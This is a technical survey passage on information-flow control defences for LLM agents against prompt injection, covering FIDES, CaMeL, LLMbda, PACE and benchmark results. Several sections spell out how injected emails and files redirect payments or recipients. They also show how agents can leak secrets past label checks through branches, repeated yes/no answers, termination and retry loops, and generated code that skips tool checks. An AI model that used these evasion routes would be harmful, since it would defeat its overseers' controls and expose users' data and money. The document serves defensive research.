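A sound analysis done before an agent runs has to assume that the prompt for any model call may contain a hostile email. During a run, the harness can track which messages have entered the prompt and keep some of them out. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses this information in FIDES, a Microsoft agent design that labels everything the loop handles and checks the labels before each tool call.

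### The labelled loop

A FIDES label records the data's integrity, written T for trusted or U for untrusted, and the set of people who may read the data. When two pieces of data are combined, their labels are joined. The result is U if either piece is U, and only people who may read both pieces may read it. If the clerk and the auditor may read one file, and the clerk and her manager may read another, only the clerk may read a text built from both.

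The harness consists of a loop, which queries the model and runs tools, and a planner, the code that keeps the conversation history and decides what the loop does next. A datastore stands for everything the tools can read or change, such as the inbox, the ledger and the supplier register, and every item in it has a label. One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The planner appends the newest message to the history and joins the message's label to the history's label.
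2. If the message came from the user or a tool, the loop sends the history to the model. The response gets the join of the labels of everything in the prompt.
3. If the response is a tool call, the decision to make the call and each of its arguments inherit the response's label.
4. The loop tests the labelled call against the policy and runs the tool only if the call passes.
5. The loop labels the tool's result and everything the tool wrote, and starts again with the result as the newest message.

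For the last step, let R(f) be the datastore items that tool f may read, W(f) the items it may write, and τ(x) the label of item x. A call f(a₁, …, aₙ) has a label ℓ_f for the decision to make it and a label ℓᵢ for each argument. The result gets the label

ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ ⊔ (the join of τ(x) for all x in R(f)),

and so does every item in W(f). This keeps track of taint outside the conversation as well. If the assistant saves a note after reading a hostile email, the note is still untrusted when the assistant opens it next week.

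A reader can easily verify the gating from about a dozen lines of pseudocode, because the loop runs a tool in only one branch, directly after the test. The loop passes the tool the same arguments it tested. In the pseudocode, a failed test ends the run, but the implementation reports the refusal to the model, which can then try another approach.

### Two policies

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The trusted-context policy, for consequential calls, permits f(a₁, …, aₙ) only if

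integrity(ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ) = T.

The permitted-readers policy, for tools that send data out, permits sending an argument a to a set of recipients R only if

R ⊆ readers(ℓ_a).

The permitted-readers policy limits the damage from prompt injection. An injected instruction can still trigger the call, but the assistant can send ledger figures only to people who may see them anyway. Under the trusted-context policy alone, the assistant can disclose a secret, but only if no untrusted text has influenced the decision. Costa and colleagues treat such a disclosure as intentional, a form of *robust declassification*. A tool that must satisfy both policies gets the strongest protection.

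For the invoice assistant, pay_invoice would need the trusted-context policy, and search_web would need the permitted-readers policy, with the search company as the recipient. Somebody has to assign a policy to every tool, and the loop enforces only those assignments. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that persist from one user request to the next, notes that some rival systems replace simple label comparisons with a custom policy for each tool. Custom policies can express more, but the guarantee then depends on each one being correct and complete.

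### The same task, with and without the email in the prompt

Suppose the clerk types, "Summarise the newest email from the paper supplier and send the summary to my manager." The company lets all staff read supplier email, so sending the summary satisfies the permitted-readers policy and only integrity matters.

With the basic planner, the history starts trusted. The model calls read_email, which passes because reading has no consequential effect. The inbox is an untrusted item in the datastore, so the email comes back with the label U, and from then on the history is untrusted too. The model writes a summary and calls send_email with the manager's address. Every part of that call inherits U, so the loop refuses it. The address is the one the clerk asked for, but the model produced it after reading the email, and the label doesn't record whether the address came from the clerk's request or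 from the email.

FIDES avoids this by keeping the email out of the history. When a tool result would raise the history's label, the planner stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, such as #email. It hides only the parts that would raise the label, so a trusted timestamp can stay visible beside an untrusted message body. The model can pass #email to another tool, and the planner replaces the name with the contents and their label just before the call.

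To get a summary, the model passes #email to a second, *quarantined* model, which has no tools. The answer goes into another variable, #summary, again labelled U. This arrangement is the dual-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The main model then calls send_email with the manager's address and #summary as the body. The two runs end in calls with different labels:

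| Part of the send_email call | Basic planner | Results hidden in variables |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to send | U | T |
| Recipient | U | T |
| Message body | U | U |

An injected instruction in the email can still affect the summary. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary, and an injection could also cause the manager to receive a message the attacker wrote. The injected instruction can't change the recipient or trigger another call.

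The trusted-context policy above would refuse even this second call, because it joins the labels of all the arguments and the body is untrusted. So send_email needs a weaker version that checks the decision and the recipient but exempts the body. Choosing what to exempt is itself a security decision. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues ignored argument labels altogether, including for money transfers. Under that version, the clerk could ask the assistant to pay the newest invoice, the quarantined model could copy an account number out of the email, and the loop would let pay_invoice run, because the decision to pay came from a trusted history. Whoever sent the invoice would choose where the money went, which the company's policy forbids. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write the policy with a separate limit for each argument,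 so the company can require a trusted account number and still accept an amount from the email.

### Answers of limited size

Variables are enough when the same calls work regardless of what the email contains. But when the clerk asks the assistant to set a reminder if the supplier wants early payment, the main model needs information from the email before it can choose its next call. It could use a tool called `inspect`, which copies a variable into the history, but that makes the history untrusted for the rest of the run.

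FIDES offers a narrower route. The main model asks the quarantined model a question and specifies the type of the answer, and the software that generates the text enforces that type. Costa and colleagues order the types by how much information they can carry,

yes/no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text,

and add the type to the label. A yes/no answer drawn from an untrusted email is still untrusted, but the policy can accept untrusted yes/no answers where it would refuse untrusted text. One such answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among n options at most log₂ n bits, which leaves no room for an injected instruction.

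The attacker still controls the bit, so an email that makes the quarantined model answer "yes" sets the reminder, whatever the supplier wanted. Small answers also add up, and the label doesn't show how many there have been, because the join of two yes/no labels is again a yes/no label. Thirty-four yes/no answers can encode any ten-digit account number. The main model composes the questions, so the attacker can't simply demand thirty-four of them, but each answer that enters the history can influence the next question. A policy meant to limit the total would have to keep a running count.

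### What explicit secrecy guarantees

The formal property that Costa and colleagues claim for the labelled loop is *explicit secrecy*, which Schoepe and colleagues defined in 2016. Divide the datastore into public and secret items, and write d₁ =_L d₂ when two datastores agree on every public item. Run the agent from d₁ and record g, the combined effect of its tool calls on the datastore. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every such run and every d₂ with d₁ =_L d₂,

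g(d₁) =_L g(d₂).

Repeating the same calls on a datastore with different secrets must leave the public items looking the same. This definition holds the sequence of calls fixed, so it ignores implicit flows. Costa and colleagues accept this weakness because the stronger property, noninterference, would in effect forbid any publicly visible write after the agent had called a tool that can read secrets.

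The paper gives the definitions and a lemma showing that g correctly describes a run of several steps, but no full proof that the labelled loop satisfies the property. Read literally, the definition also allows the most obvious leak. Suppose run_python adds up the ledger and the model puts the secret total, €48,300, in an email to a supplier. The formal model keeps the conversation history outside the datastore, so by the time the assistant sends the email, the total is a constant in the call. The recorded effect is "put €48,300 in the outbox" whatever the ledger contains, so the definition is satisfied despite the leak.

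The mechanism handles this case better than the definition does. The total keeps the ledger's label as it passes through the history and into the call, so the permitted-readers policy blocks the call. The definition would probably match what the loop does if it counted the history and the hidden variables as part of the datastore.

Whichever version of the definition one uses, the guarantee depends on several assumptions:

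- Every effect on the world goes through the loop's call step. The loop doesn't test the final reply to the user, for instance, so a reply that loads a remote image when displayed could disclose data without any check.
- R(f) and W(f) list everything that each tool reads and writes. For an unconfined run_python they would have to include everything the process can reach, so every result would get the most restrictive label.
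- The initial labels are right. By default, FIDES labels the user's own message trusted and public. The clerk who pastes this week's ledger into her request has then labelled it public.
- The tools work as intended, and nobody learns anything from timing or the size of network traffic.

### Attempts to taint less

Joining the labels of everything in the prompt is sound, but the model may have ignored much of it. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in ordinary programs that call a language model. In calls from 2,103 families of open-source repositories, 12–14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. The plain join is right most of the time, at least for single calls, and even a perfect method would remove only about one label in eight. An agent's history grows with every step and may contain a larger share of irrelevant text.

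The harness can get a less restrictive label by having the model generate the response again. As Costa and colleagues describe it, permissive propagation, a method by Siddiqui and colleagues, identifies the messages that influenced a response and has the model answer again from those messages alone. If the invoice assistant didn't need an email to write its reply, the harness drops the email, and the new reply is computed without it. This keeps the label sound for explicit flows, whereas without the second generation the label would depend on an estimate of what the model had used. A mistake in choosing the messages can make the reply worse but doesn't weaken security. The email may still have influenced which messages the method kept, which is an implicit flow.

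RTBAS (Zhong and colleagues, 2025) relies on such estimates. It uses a language model as a judge, together with the model's *attention* (the weights it gives each earlier token), to decide which parts of the history a tool call depends on. Xu and colleagues tested an attention-based version on prompts where the output repeated a planted name or number word for word, so the flow was certain. This version found only 42–77% of these flows, depending on the model, so it isn't sound.

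Geometric Information Flow, or GIF, comes with a theorem. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, start from the lists of numbers, called embeddings, that represent each token inside the model. They add a small random disturbance U, with variance τ, to the embeddings of one stretch of the prompt, and measure how much the next token Y reveals about the disturbance. This quantity is the mutual information I(U; Y), and they prove that

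I(U; Y) ≤ ½ log det(I + τM) + o(τ), where M = JᵀWᵀFWJ.

Here J describes how the model's internal state responds to the disturbance, W turns that state into a score for each possible token, and F describes how much the output probabilities move when the scores change. The term o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. A proof checker has verified the theorem. In one example, a job applicant's CV contains an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent complies. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the injected text and 27 bits to the employer's hiring criteria.

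The theorem covers tiny changes to the existing text, but an attacker can replace the whole email. This gap matters most when the model is almost certain of its answer. Xu and colleagues give a small example in which a model chooses between two tokens with scores 20u and 0, where u is the input. At u = 1 the model is almost certain of the first token, and the sensitivity GIF relies on is less than one millionth. At u = −1 the answer flips. Likewise, if an invoice assistant were certain that an invoice was overdue, the invoice would show almost no measured influence even though it determined the answer. Such certainty is common. In one in five outputs from Qwen3-8B, an open model, the alternatives to the chosen tokens together had less than 1% of the probability.

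Štorek and colleagues use GIF to pick out the most influential passages, and a language model, rather than the bound, decides what to allow after reading them. GIF finds the relevant passages well. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks with injected instructions, its rankings separated runs that violated the policy from runs that didn't with an average score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reimplementation of RTBAS's attention method scored 0.84. GIF's rankings stayed useful when computed with a much smaller model than the one that ran the agent, but the theorem then applies only to the smaller model.

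Low attention, like low sensitivity, doesn't show that an input had no influence. Xu and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, a passage can influence the output only if later tokens attend to it. But they also construct a case where the attention is about two parts in a billion and changing the passage still flips the answer. Their tool, Sightline, offers a statistical guarantee instead. It learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate real use, then sets a threshold so that it misses at most a chosen share of real flows, such as 1%. At the 1% setting, it removed 44–66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model, while GIF's signal removed at most about 12% at the same miss rate. In tests on an agent, Sightline removed about half of the unnecessary labels and let no attack through.

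The 1% figure holds only if new calls resemble the examples used to set the threshold, so it doesn't bound how often a deliberate attack would succeed. The remaining options for a proof are the plain join, regeneration from fewer messages, and keeping data out of the prompt. *APPA* (2026) cautiously keeps the plain join and changes the monitor around it so that an agent can recover after a refusal.

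### What enforcement costs

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four simulated environments. Costa and colleagues ran them in 2025 with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic, no policy | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
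| GPT-4o, basic, policy enforced | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, policy enforced | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| o1, basic, no policy | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| o1, basic, policy enforced | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| o1, FIDES, policy enforced | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

Enforcing the policy on a basic agent roughly halves the number of tasks it completes. Hiding results in variables recovers some of the loss, and recovers more with o1, which handled the variables better. Many of the remaining failures are correct refusals. For example, several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which is what the policy is meant to prevent.

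Under attack, the basic GPT-4o agent without a policy carried out 152 injected tasks. FIDES with its policy switched off carried out 21, because nothing stopped the model from reading a variable and following the instructions in it. With the policy on, neither agent carried out any, according to the FIDES paper. AgentDojo's scoring gave FIDES three, which the paper attributes to calls that the policy had blocked or deliberately allowed. So the policy provides the security, and the variables make the agent more useful when the policy is on.

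The zero is weak evidence about how well labelling would work in a real deployment. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, so the labels matched the attacks from the start. A real deployment has no such list of attacks. In one banking task, the agent was supposed to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It changed the password because one amount was large, without opening the hidden description. Costa and colleagues had labelled amounts as trusted, so the loop allowed the change. The tests also left out the typed answers, so they don't show how well those work.

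Kolluri and colleagues, also at Microsoft, think that completion rates understate the value of these defences. Commercial agents already ask a person before most consequential actions, so a fair comparison should count the approvals. They built Prudentia on top of FIDES. It gives the model the policy for each tool and the current label of the history, and instructs it to explain why it needs a variable's contents before opening it. It can also ask the user to endorse the contents, which relabels them as trusted. The newest model they tested on AgentDojo was GPT-5:

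| Agent (GPT-5) | Tasks completed without any approval | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, approval for every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic, approval only when the policy fails | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

This is a large improvement on the 2025 results, though it depends on a capable model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without approval than FIDES (42.5% against 50.3%). It also read more text, using about 22,600 tokens per banking task with GPT-4o, compared with about 7,700 for FIDES and 1,000 for a basic agent with labels. On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, injected instructions diverted the basic agent in 15–61% of cases, depending on the model and website, and never diverted Prudentia.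 The WASP tasks were easy to protect, since posting a comment or upvoting a post doesn't require the agent to read what strangers wrote.

The order of steps also affects which actions an agent may take. *Conflux* (2026) includes this order in the plan because reading from one more source can only shrink the set of allowed actions. An agent that has to send a routine reminder and read the inbox should therefore send the reminder first. The security theorem in *Conflux* doesn't depend on this planning, and security doesn't depend on most of what Prudentia adds either, because a poor plan leads to a refusal or an extra approval but can't get a forbidden call past the test.

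Endorsement instead changes the labels that the test uses. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten to-do items, each needing a consequential call, where the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes this as separating permission to trust data from approval to perform an action. In their experiments, Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that the user would always judge correctly. They leave the design of the approval screen to future work. If the clerk endorses an email listing ten invoices, all ten account numbers become trusted, including one that an attacker has altered, and the loop will make all ten payments without asking her again. To enforce the company's payment rule, pay_invoice would need its own check on the approval and the account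 number, regardless of the label.

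## Influence that passes through branches instead of data

FIDES labels each tool call's arguments and the decision behind the call. A step the agent skips gets no label, although skipping it can reveal just as much.

### The branch not taken

Systems usually track implicit flows with a *program-counter label*, or pc, which records what data influenced the choice of the current step. *Filament* (2026), an information-flow system for the programming language Rust, uses Dorothy Denning's scheme from the 1970s. The pc rises when the program enters a branch whose condition depends on a secret, and drops back when the branch ends so that later steps aren't treated as secret unnecessarily. A run-time monitor can apply the same idea by giving everything the program writes inside the branch at least the pc's label.

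Suppose the invoice assistant runs generated code that tries to tell an outsider whether the company's balance exceeds €50,000. The code can't simply send an email from inside a branch on the balance, because the call would run under a secret pc and the check would refuse it. But it can take a detour through two variables, both public at the start:

```
1  rich = true
2  tmp = true
3  if balance > 50000:  tmp = false
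4  if tmp:  rich = false
5  if rich:  send_email(outsider, "yes")
```

| | Balance above €50,000 | Balance below €50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| tmp after line 3 | false, secret | true, public |
| rich after line 4 | true, public | false, public |
| Line 5 | Sends the email | Sends nothing |

Whatever the balance, rich ends up labeled public, and its value reveals whether the balance is high. The monitor can label only the assignments that run. When the balance is high, a secret condition makes the program skip the assignment in line 4, so rich keeps its public label.

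The standard fix is to stop any program that tries to raise the label of a public variable while the pc is secret. The program now stops at line 3 if the balance is high and runs to the end if it is low. The outsider gets no email in either case, but anyone who can tell a stopped run from a finished one still learns whether the balance is high. The fix also stops some harmless programs, such as one that changes tmp in a secret branch and never uses it again.

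A checker that reads the program before it runs can examine both branches. *SPA* has the agent write a plan first, then goes through the plan and joins a pc to the label of every step inside a branch or loop. This works if the whole plan exists before execution starts, but some tasks require the agent to write more code after it has read something.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) traces the five-line example to work by Fenton and Denning in the 1970s and reports the same leak in CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues. In CaMeL, a privileged model turns the user's request into a restricted Python program before reading any untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program, labels its values and checks policies at tool calls. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text, as in FIDES. The interpreter tracks the pc, so it blocks the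 direct version of the leak, but it does not apply the repair.

Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer string made the value trusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose dynamic types, exceptions and reflection make static analysis hard and prevent strong guarantees about information flow.

### A language in which the conversation has a label

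Garby and colleagues address this with LLMbda, a small programming language with precise rules for labels. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language built from functions, with operations for interacting with a model. Its simplest labels are sets that may contain U for untrusted and S for secret. The join of two labels is their union, and l ⊑ m means that every element of l is also in m.

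Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. Write l_c for the conversation's label. The main operations are:

| Operation | What it does | Rule for labels |
|---|---|---|
| send | Adds a value to the conversation | The value's label joins l_c |
| recv | Gets the model's reply, parses it as code and runs it | The code runs with its pc set to l_c |
| fork | Runs an expression in a copy of the conversation, then restores the original | The result keeps its label, and l_c returns to what it was |
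| clear | Empties the conversation | l_c drops to the current pc |
| assert | Tests a value's label against a policy | The program stops if the test fails |

The program also stops at a send, recv or clear unless pc ⊑ l_c. This is the same repair used for the five-line example, with the conversation treated as a variable. In one demonstration, a program sends the model a message that x is false. If a secret condition holds, it sends a second message that x is true. It then asks for x. The interpreter stops the run at the second message, because a program may not write to a public conversation while its pc is secret.

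The rule for recv covers generated code. If the conversation contains a hostile email, any code in the model's reply starts with an untrusted pc, and everything it computes is untrusted. A developer who wants trusted code must therefore generate it from a conversation that doesn't contain the email.

In LLMbda, a program can question a quarantined model using the operations fork and clear. It forks the conversation, clears the copy, gives it the email and a question, and returns the answer with its untrusted label. This separation takes a few lines of code in LLMbda, whereas FIDES and CaMeL build it into their architecture. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) is similar but also lets the isolated model use tools, because the labels restrict its calls after it has read untrusted text.

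Garby and colleagues tried both arrangements on a request to send Bob a reminder about a meeting. Bob's last email ended with an injected postscript asking for a cancellation note instead. The agent with a single conversation sent the cancellation, while the agent that wrote its program first sent the reminder. The second agent's send_email function asserted that the subject and body were trusted, but the policy didn't check the recipient's address, which carried the label U because the quarantined model had extracted it from the email. For the company's payments, the assert would have to cover the account number.

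### Noninterference when the model's answers are random

For an ordinary deterministic program, LLMbda aims for *termination-insensitive* noninterference. This version compares only runs that finish, so it allows secret data to affect whether the program finishes.

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the comparison has to be between probabilities. Let D(C, e) be the probabilities of the final outcomes when program e starts with conversation C, and let Dₘ(C, e) be the same probabilities after merging outcomes that look alike to an observer allowed to see labels up to m. Both are *subdistributions*, meaning their probabilities may add up to less than 1. The missing probability is the chance that the run never finishes or the monitor stops it.

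Garby and colleagues tried comparing probabilities only among the runs that finish and found that this was the wrong definition. A coin toss shows why. A program asks the model for heads or tails, each with probability ½. If the answer is heads and the balance is above €50,000, the program attempts a forbidden write and the monitor stops it.

| Outcome | Balance below €50,000 | Balance above €50,000 |
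|---|---|---|
| Heads | ½ | 0 |
| Tails | ½ | ½ |
| Stopped | 0 | ½ |

Among finished runs, the chance of tails is ½ in one column and 1 in the other. Under the definition, this would be a violation, even though the monitor worked as intended.

The definition that Garby and colleagues adopted asks whether the two columns could become equal if more runs finished. Subdistributions μ and ν are *compatible*, written μ ⌣ ν, if some subdistribution ω is at least as large as both for every outcome. This amounts to the test

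Σ max(μ(q), ν(q)) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all final outcomes q. In the table the larger values are ½ and ½, so the columns are compatible. If the program answered "tails" instead of stopping, the second column would have probability 1 for tails, the sum would be 1½, and the columns would be incompatible.

Write x ~ₘ y when x and y differ only in parts that the observer at level m may not see. Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, or TIPNI, is then:

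TIPNI(m): if C₀ ~ₘ C₁ and e₀ ~ₘ e₁, then Dₘ(C₀, e₀) ⌣ Dₘ(C₁, e₁), for any starting pc.

Compatibility also limits the leak. Let div(μ) be the missing probability in μ, and measure the difference between two subdistributions by ½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)|. Then

½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ ½ (div(μ) + div(ν)).

For the coin toss, both sides equal ¼. If the program always finishes, the right-hand side is zero and the observer's two distributions are identical. The bound is weak for a program that often stops early. The repaired five-line program always finishes when the balance is low and never when it is high, so the bound is ½, and anyone who can tell whether the program stopped early can learn from a single run whether the balance is high or low.

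LLMbda satisfies TIPNI at every level m for every program without endorsement, including programs that ask the model for code and run it. The proof uses a second evaluator that replaces a computation with an empty record as soon as its label rises above m. Skipping can only make more runs finish, so the second evaluator's probabilities are at least as large as the original evaluator's. Its probabilities are the same for both inputs because it never uses the data that differs between them. Its subdistribution is therefore the ω that compatibility requires.

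The theorem assumes nothing about how the interpreter parses the model's replies. Even if an attacker could make the model produce any program they chose, that program would still start with the conversation's label.

### What full noninterference rules out

Noninterference nearly bans public writes after an agent reads secrets, which led Costa and colleagues to reject it for FIDES. The restriction seriously limits an agent with one growing conversation, where every later decision may depend on the secret. With fork, the invoice assistant can total the ledger in a separate conversation, store the result for the clerk and then email a supplier about something else. The main conversation never becomes secret, so LLMbda allows the email.

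Some tasks need a public action to depend on a secret. If the clerk asks the assistant to tell a supplier whether the company can pay this week, the answer must reveal something about the ledger, which noninterference forbids. The program then needs declassification, a deliberate exception for that answer.

Explicit secrecy ignores implicit flows, which is riskier when the agent writes code. Costa and colleagues expect an observer of the tool calls to infer only limited information from the agent's decisions. But a loop in generated code could go through the balance bit by bit and send "yes" for each 1 and "no" for each 0. Seventeen such messages, each a fixed word, would reveal any balance up to €131,071. Garby and colleagues make the same criticism more generally, arguing that leaks through control can be efficient where code and data are interchangeable.

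LLMbda's exception for integrity is endorsement. A label has an integrity part and a secrecy part. When a program endorses a value with secrecy s and requests integrity i, the result's label is

pc ⊔ (i, s).

Endorsement doesn't change the secrecy part, so a program can't use it to make a ledger figure public. It also has no effect in code that runs with an untrusted pc, because the join restores the untrusted mark.

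A second theorem guarantees TIPNI for programs that endorse, for any observer who may see data of every integrity level. Neither hostile inputs nor endorsements can expose secrets to that observer, apart from what termination reveals. For the invoice assistant, this protects the rule about ledger figures but not the rule about payments, because a program that endorses an account number from an email can then pay that account.

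One endorsement can also lead to others. If a program endorses a hostile email too early and then asks the model to write code based on it, that code runs as trusted and can endorse more data. Garby and colleagues suggest marking endorsed values so that a program can't endorse them twice, and limiting endorsement to values from a fixed list, such as five categories for an email. The program has to endorse the value before comparing it with the list, because branching on the untrusted value would raise the pc and cancel the endorsement. They have not proved a formal guarantee for either restriction.

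### When code alone fixes the output

A developer may want to remove a check from a call that can't leak anything. *PACE* gives a condition under which this is safe and shows why inspecting the code is often not enough. Its example is a mail skill, a reusable package whose code always calls `send_email(body)` and whose written instructions tell the model how to compose the body. One version of the instructions uses a fixed template, and another tells the model to copy a password from its context. Both versions have the same code, so no proof about the code can distinguish them, and a sound procedure that relies on such a proof must keep the check for both.

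Let v be the inputs that reach the code around the call, s a secret, and F(v, s) what the code emits. Apart from technical conditions, removing the check is safe if

- F(v, s₀) = F(v, s₁) for all v, s₀ and s₁, including whether the call happens at all and any metadata it exposes; and
- the probability distribution of v is the same for every value of the secret.

Ordinary program analysis can prove the first condition. The second depends on how the model chooses the inputs, so it amounts to noninterference for the model. It holds if the code fixes all the inputs, as when the assistant ends every run by emailing the clerk the words "Weekly run finished". It fails if the model writes the email after reading the ledger. A labelled conversation can sometimes establish the second condition. If v comes from a conversation that LLMbda labels public, and the program always finishes, TIPNI guarantees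 that the distribution of v is independent of the ledger.

Where the condition fails, PACE checks each call just before it executes. One part of the check builds a graph of recorded influences and looks for a minimum cut between untrusted or protected data and an unsafe effect. The other compares the call's declared effects with what the user's request authorised. The graph search leaves out control edges, and *PACE* does not claim noninterference. Usually the only available cut is to block the call, because the data that influenced the call's arguments may also have influenced the model's decision to make it.

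The proofs about cuts apply to a strict configuration, but all the experiments used a looser one that can restore a blocked call if the effect check accepts it. An ablation with the model Qwen-3.8-27B on AgentDojo shows why the looser one was used. The path check alone reduced task completion from 76.8% to 13.6%, while the full system completed 67.2% of tasks. The path check, the effect check and the full system each stopped every attack in that test, so it provides no evidence that the path check adds security beyond the effect check.

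### A verified interpreter and its results

Garby and colleagues wrote LLMbda's interpreter in Lean, a proof checker that is also a programming language. The interpreter makes the calls to the model, so the theorems apply to the harness that actually runs. Another theorem connects this program to the probabilities in TIPNI. If the model's replies follow the assumed distribution, the interpreter produces each outcome with exactly the probability that the language's rules assign to it.

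The proof does not cover the code that sends requests over the network. It also assumes that each reply depends only on the conversation sent with the request. A model service that kept a memory between requests would break this assumption, since clearing the conversation would no longer remove the influence of an earlier email.

The team tested an agent called Randori on the banking tasks in AgentDojo. Like CaMeL, Randori has a model write a program for the task before it sees untrusted data. Programs often fail at first, and a new attempt based on an error from real data would carry the labels of that data. Randori therefore practises on invented data, with a placeholder for file contents and payment tools that do nothing. After practice, the model writes the final program, which runs on the real data. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack:

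| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0% | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori without endorsement | not tested | 62.5% | 54.2% |
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | not tested | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | not tested | 37.5% |

Randori does about as well as CaMeL does without policies and completes far more tasks than CaMeL does with them. There were only 16 tasks, each run three times, and the 95% confidence intervals extend 19 to 27 points either way. But Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and the model that writes its programs may endorse data to get past them. Randori's advantage is smaller in the rows without endorsement, which are a fairer comparison with CaMeL's strict mode.

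Across three models, Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. This is weak evidence for the labels, because about two-thirds of the attacks needed a tool call that the program for the user's task would never contain. Writing the program before reading the attack is usually enough to defeat those. Even with its policies off, CaMeL resisted all but five of the 622 runs that finished. The benchmark didn't include programs designed to leak through branches, so the support for TIPNI comes from the proof.

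Both successful attacks on Randori involved a request to pay a bill described in a file. The attacker replaced the contents of the file, the program endorsed the payment details, and the money went to the attacker. Garby and colleagues consider this outside the scope of information-flow control because the user had asked the agent to follow the file. A company that allows account numbers only from its register would count the payment as a violation, and refusing the endorsement would prevent it.

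*PACE* also tested CaMeL, on all of AgentDojo, with less favourable results. The most effective group of attacks on each model succeeded 0.3% of the time with Qwen-3.8-27B, 28% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 36% with GPT-5.6-luna. In Garby and colleagues' tests, CaMeL with its policies on blocked every attack in the runs that finished. The tasks, models and configurations differed, so the results don't directly conflict, but they show how much a benchmark score depends on the setup. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with changing environments, CaMeL completed at most 3.75% of tasks, while undefended agents completed 63–75%. A plan written before the agent has read anything is probably a poor fit for such tasks.

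### Outside the calculus

TIPNI allows secret data to determine whether a run stops, and code around the interpreter can turn this small leak into a large one. CaMeL runs its interpreter inside an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure. If each attempt stops exactly when the balance exceeds a chosen threshold, 17 attempts are enough to find a balance below €100,000 to the nearest euro. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes to the next attempt, but without a formal guarantee. Code inside LLMbda can't catch a label error, so Randori can't build such a loop in its own language, but an operator's script that restarts failed runs could still create one from outside.

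Real effects create another gap. In LLMbda, sending an email means adding an entry to a record of the world's state, and TIPNI compares the records only at the end of runs that finish. Consider this program:

```
for k = 1, 2, 3, ...:
    send_email(outsider, k)
    if balance < 1000 * k:  tmp = false
```

The monitor stops the program at the first k for which the balance is below k thousand euros. No run finishes, so TIPNI holds. With a real mail server, though, the outsider has already received the numbers up to k and knows the balance to within €1,000. Askarov, Hunt, Sabelfeld and Sands pointed out in 2008 that programs with output along the way can leak more than one bit through termination. A harness could prevent this larger leak by holding every outgoing message until the program finishes.

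The formal model also leaves out timing. A program that takes longer when the balance is high can satisfy TIPNI and still reveal the balance to someone who times it. The formal model doesn't count the company that hosts the LLM as an observer either, although that company receives every prompt, including any ledger figures in it. The invoice assistant's second rule would require a self-hosted LLM or a policy that permits this disclosure.

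LLMbda models every tool as a function inside the program, which Garby and colleagues name as a limitation. The theorems therefore don't cover what a real bank or mail server does with a request. A tool's author also has to write the right checks. In the banking agent, send_money requires a trusted recipient, but schedule_transaction checks only the amount. A program could therefore schedule a payment to an account number from a hostile file without failing any check or contradicting any theorem.

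Gating depends on how the program gets access to the tools. According to Garby and colleagues, a plan that contains no endorsements has no authority beyond the tool library, even if it comes from a fully compromised model. The code in their paper doesn't seem to enforce this. The send_money function checks its arguments and then adds an entry to the transaction list in the state record. Generated code receives the same record, and LLMbda lets any program update a record's fields, so a plan could add the payment itself and skip the checks. The new entry would have correct labels, but no check would test them. To prevent this, the language has to let generated code change the record only through the tools.

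## Types that limit what generated code can do

A type system can stop generated code from changing the banking agent's transaction record without calling send_money. If a library hides the record, and every library function that changes it runs the check first, a program that tries to bypass the library fails to compile. The compiler establishes gating from the program's text, before the program runs.

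### Effects that appear in types

In most programming languages, a function's type describes only what goes in and what comes out. Haskell is a *pure* language, in which the type also shows what the function can do to the outside world. Its standard function for writing a file, writeFile, has the effect type IO, which covers any kind of input and output. A program that performs writeFile must also have type IO, while a program of type Int can only compute a whole number.

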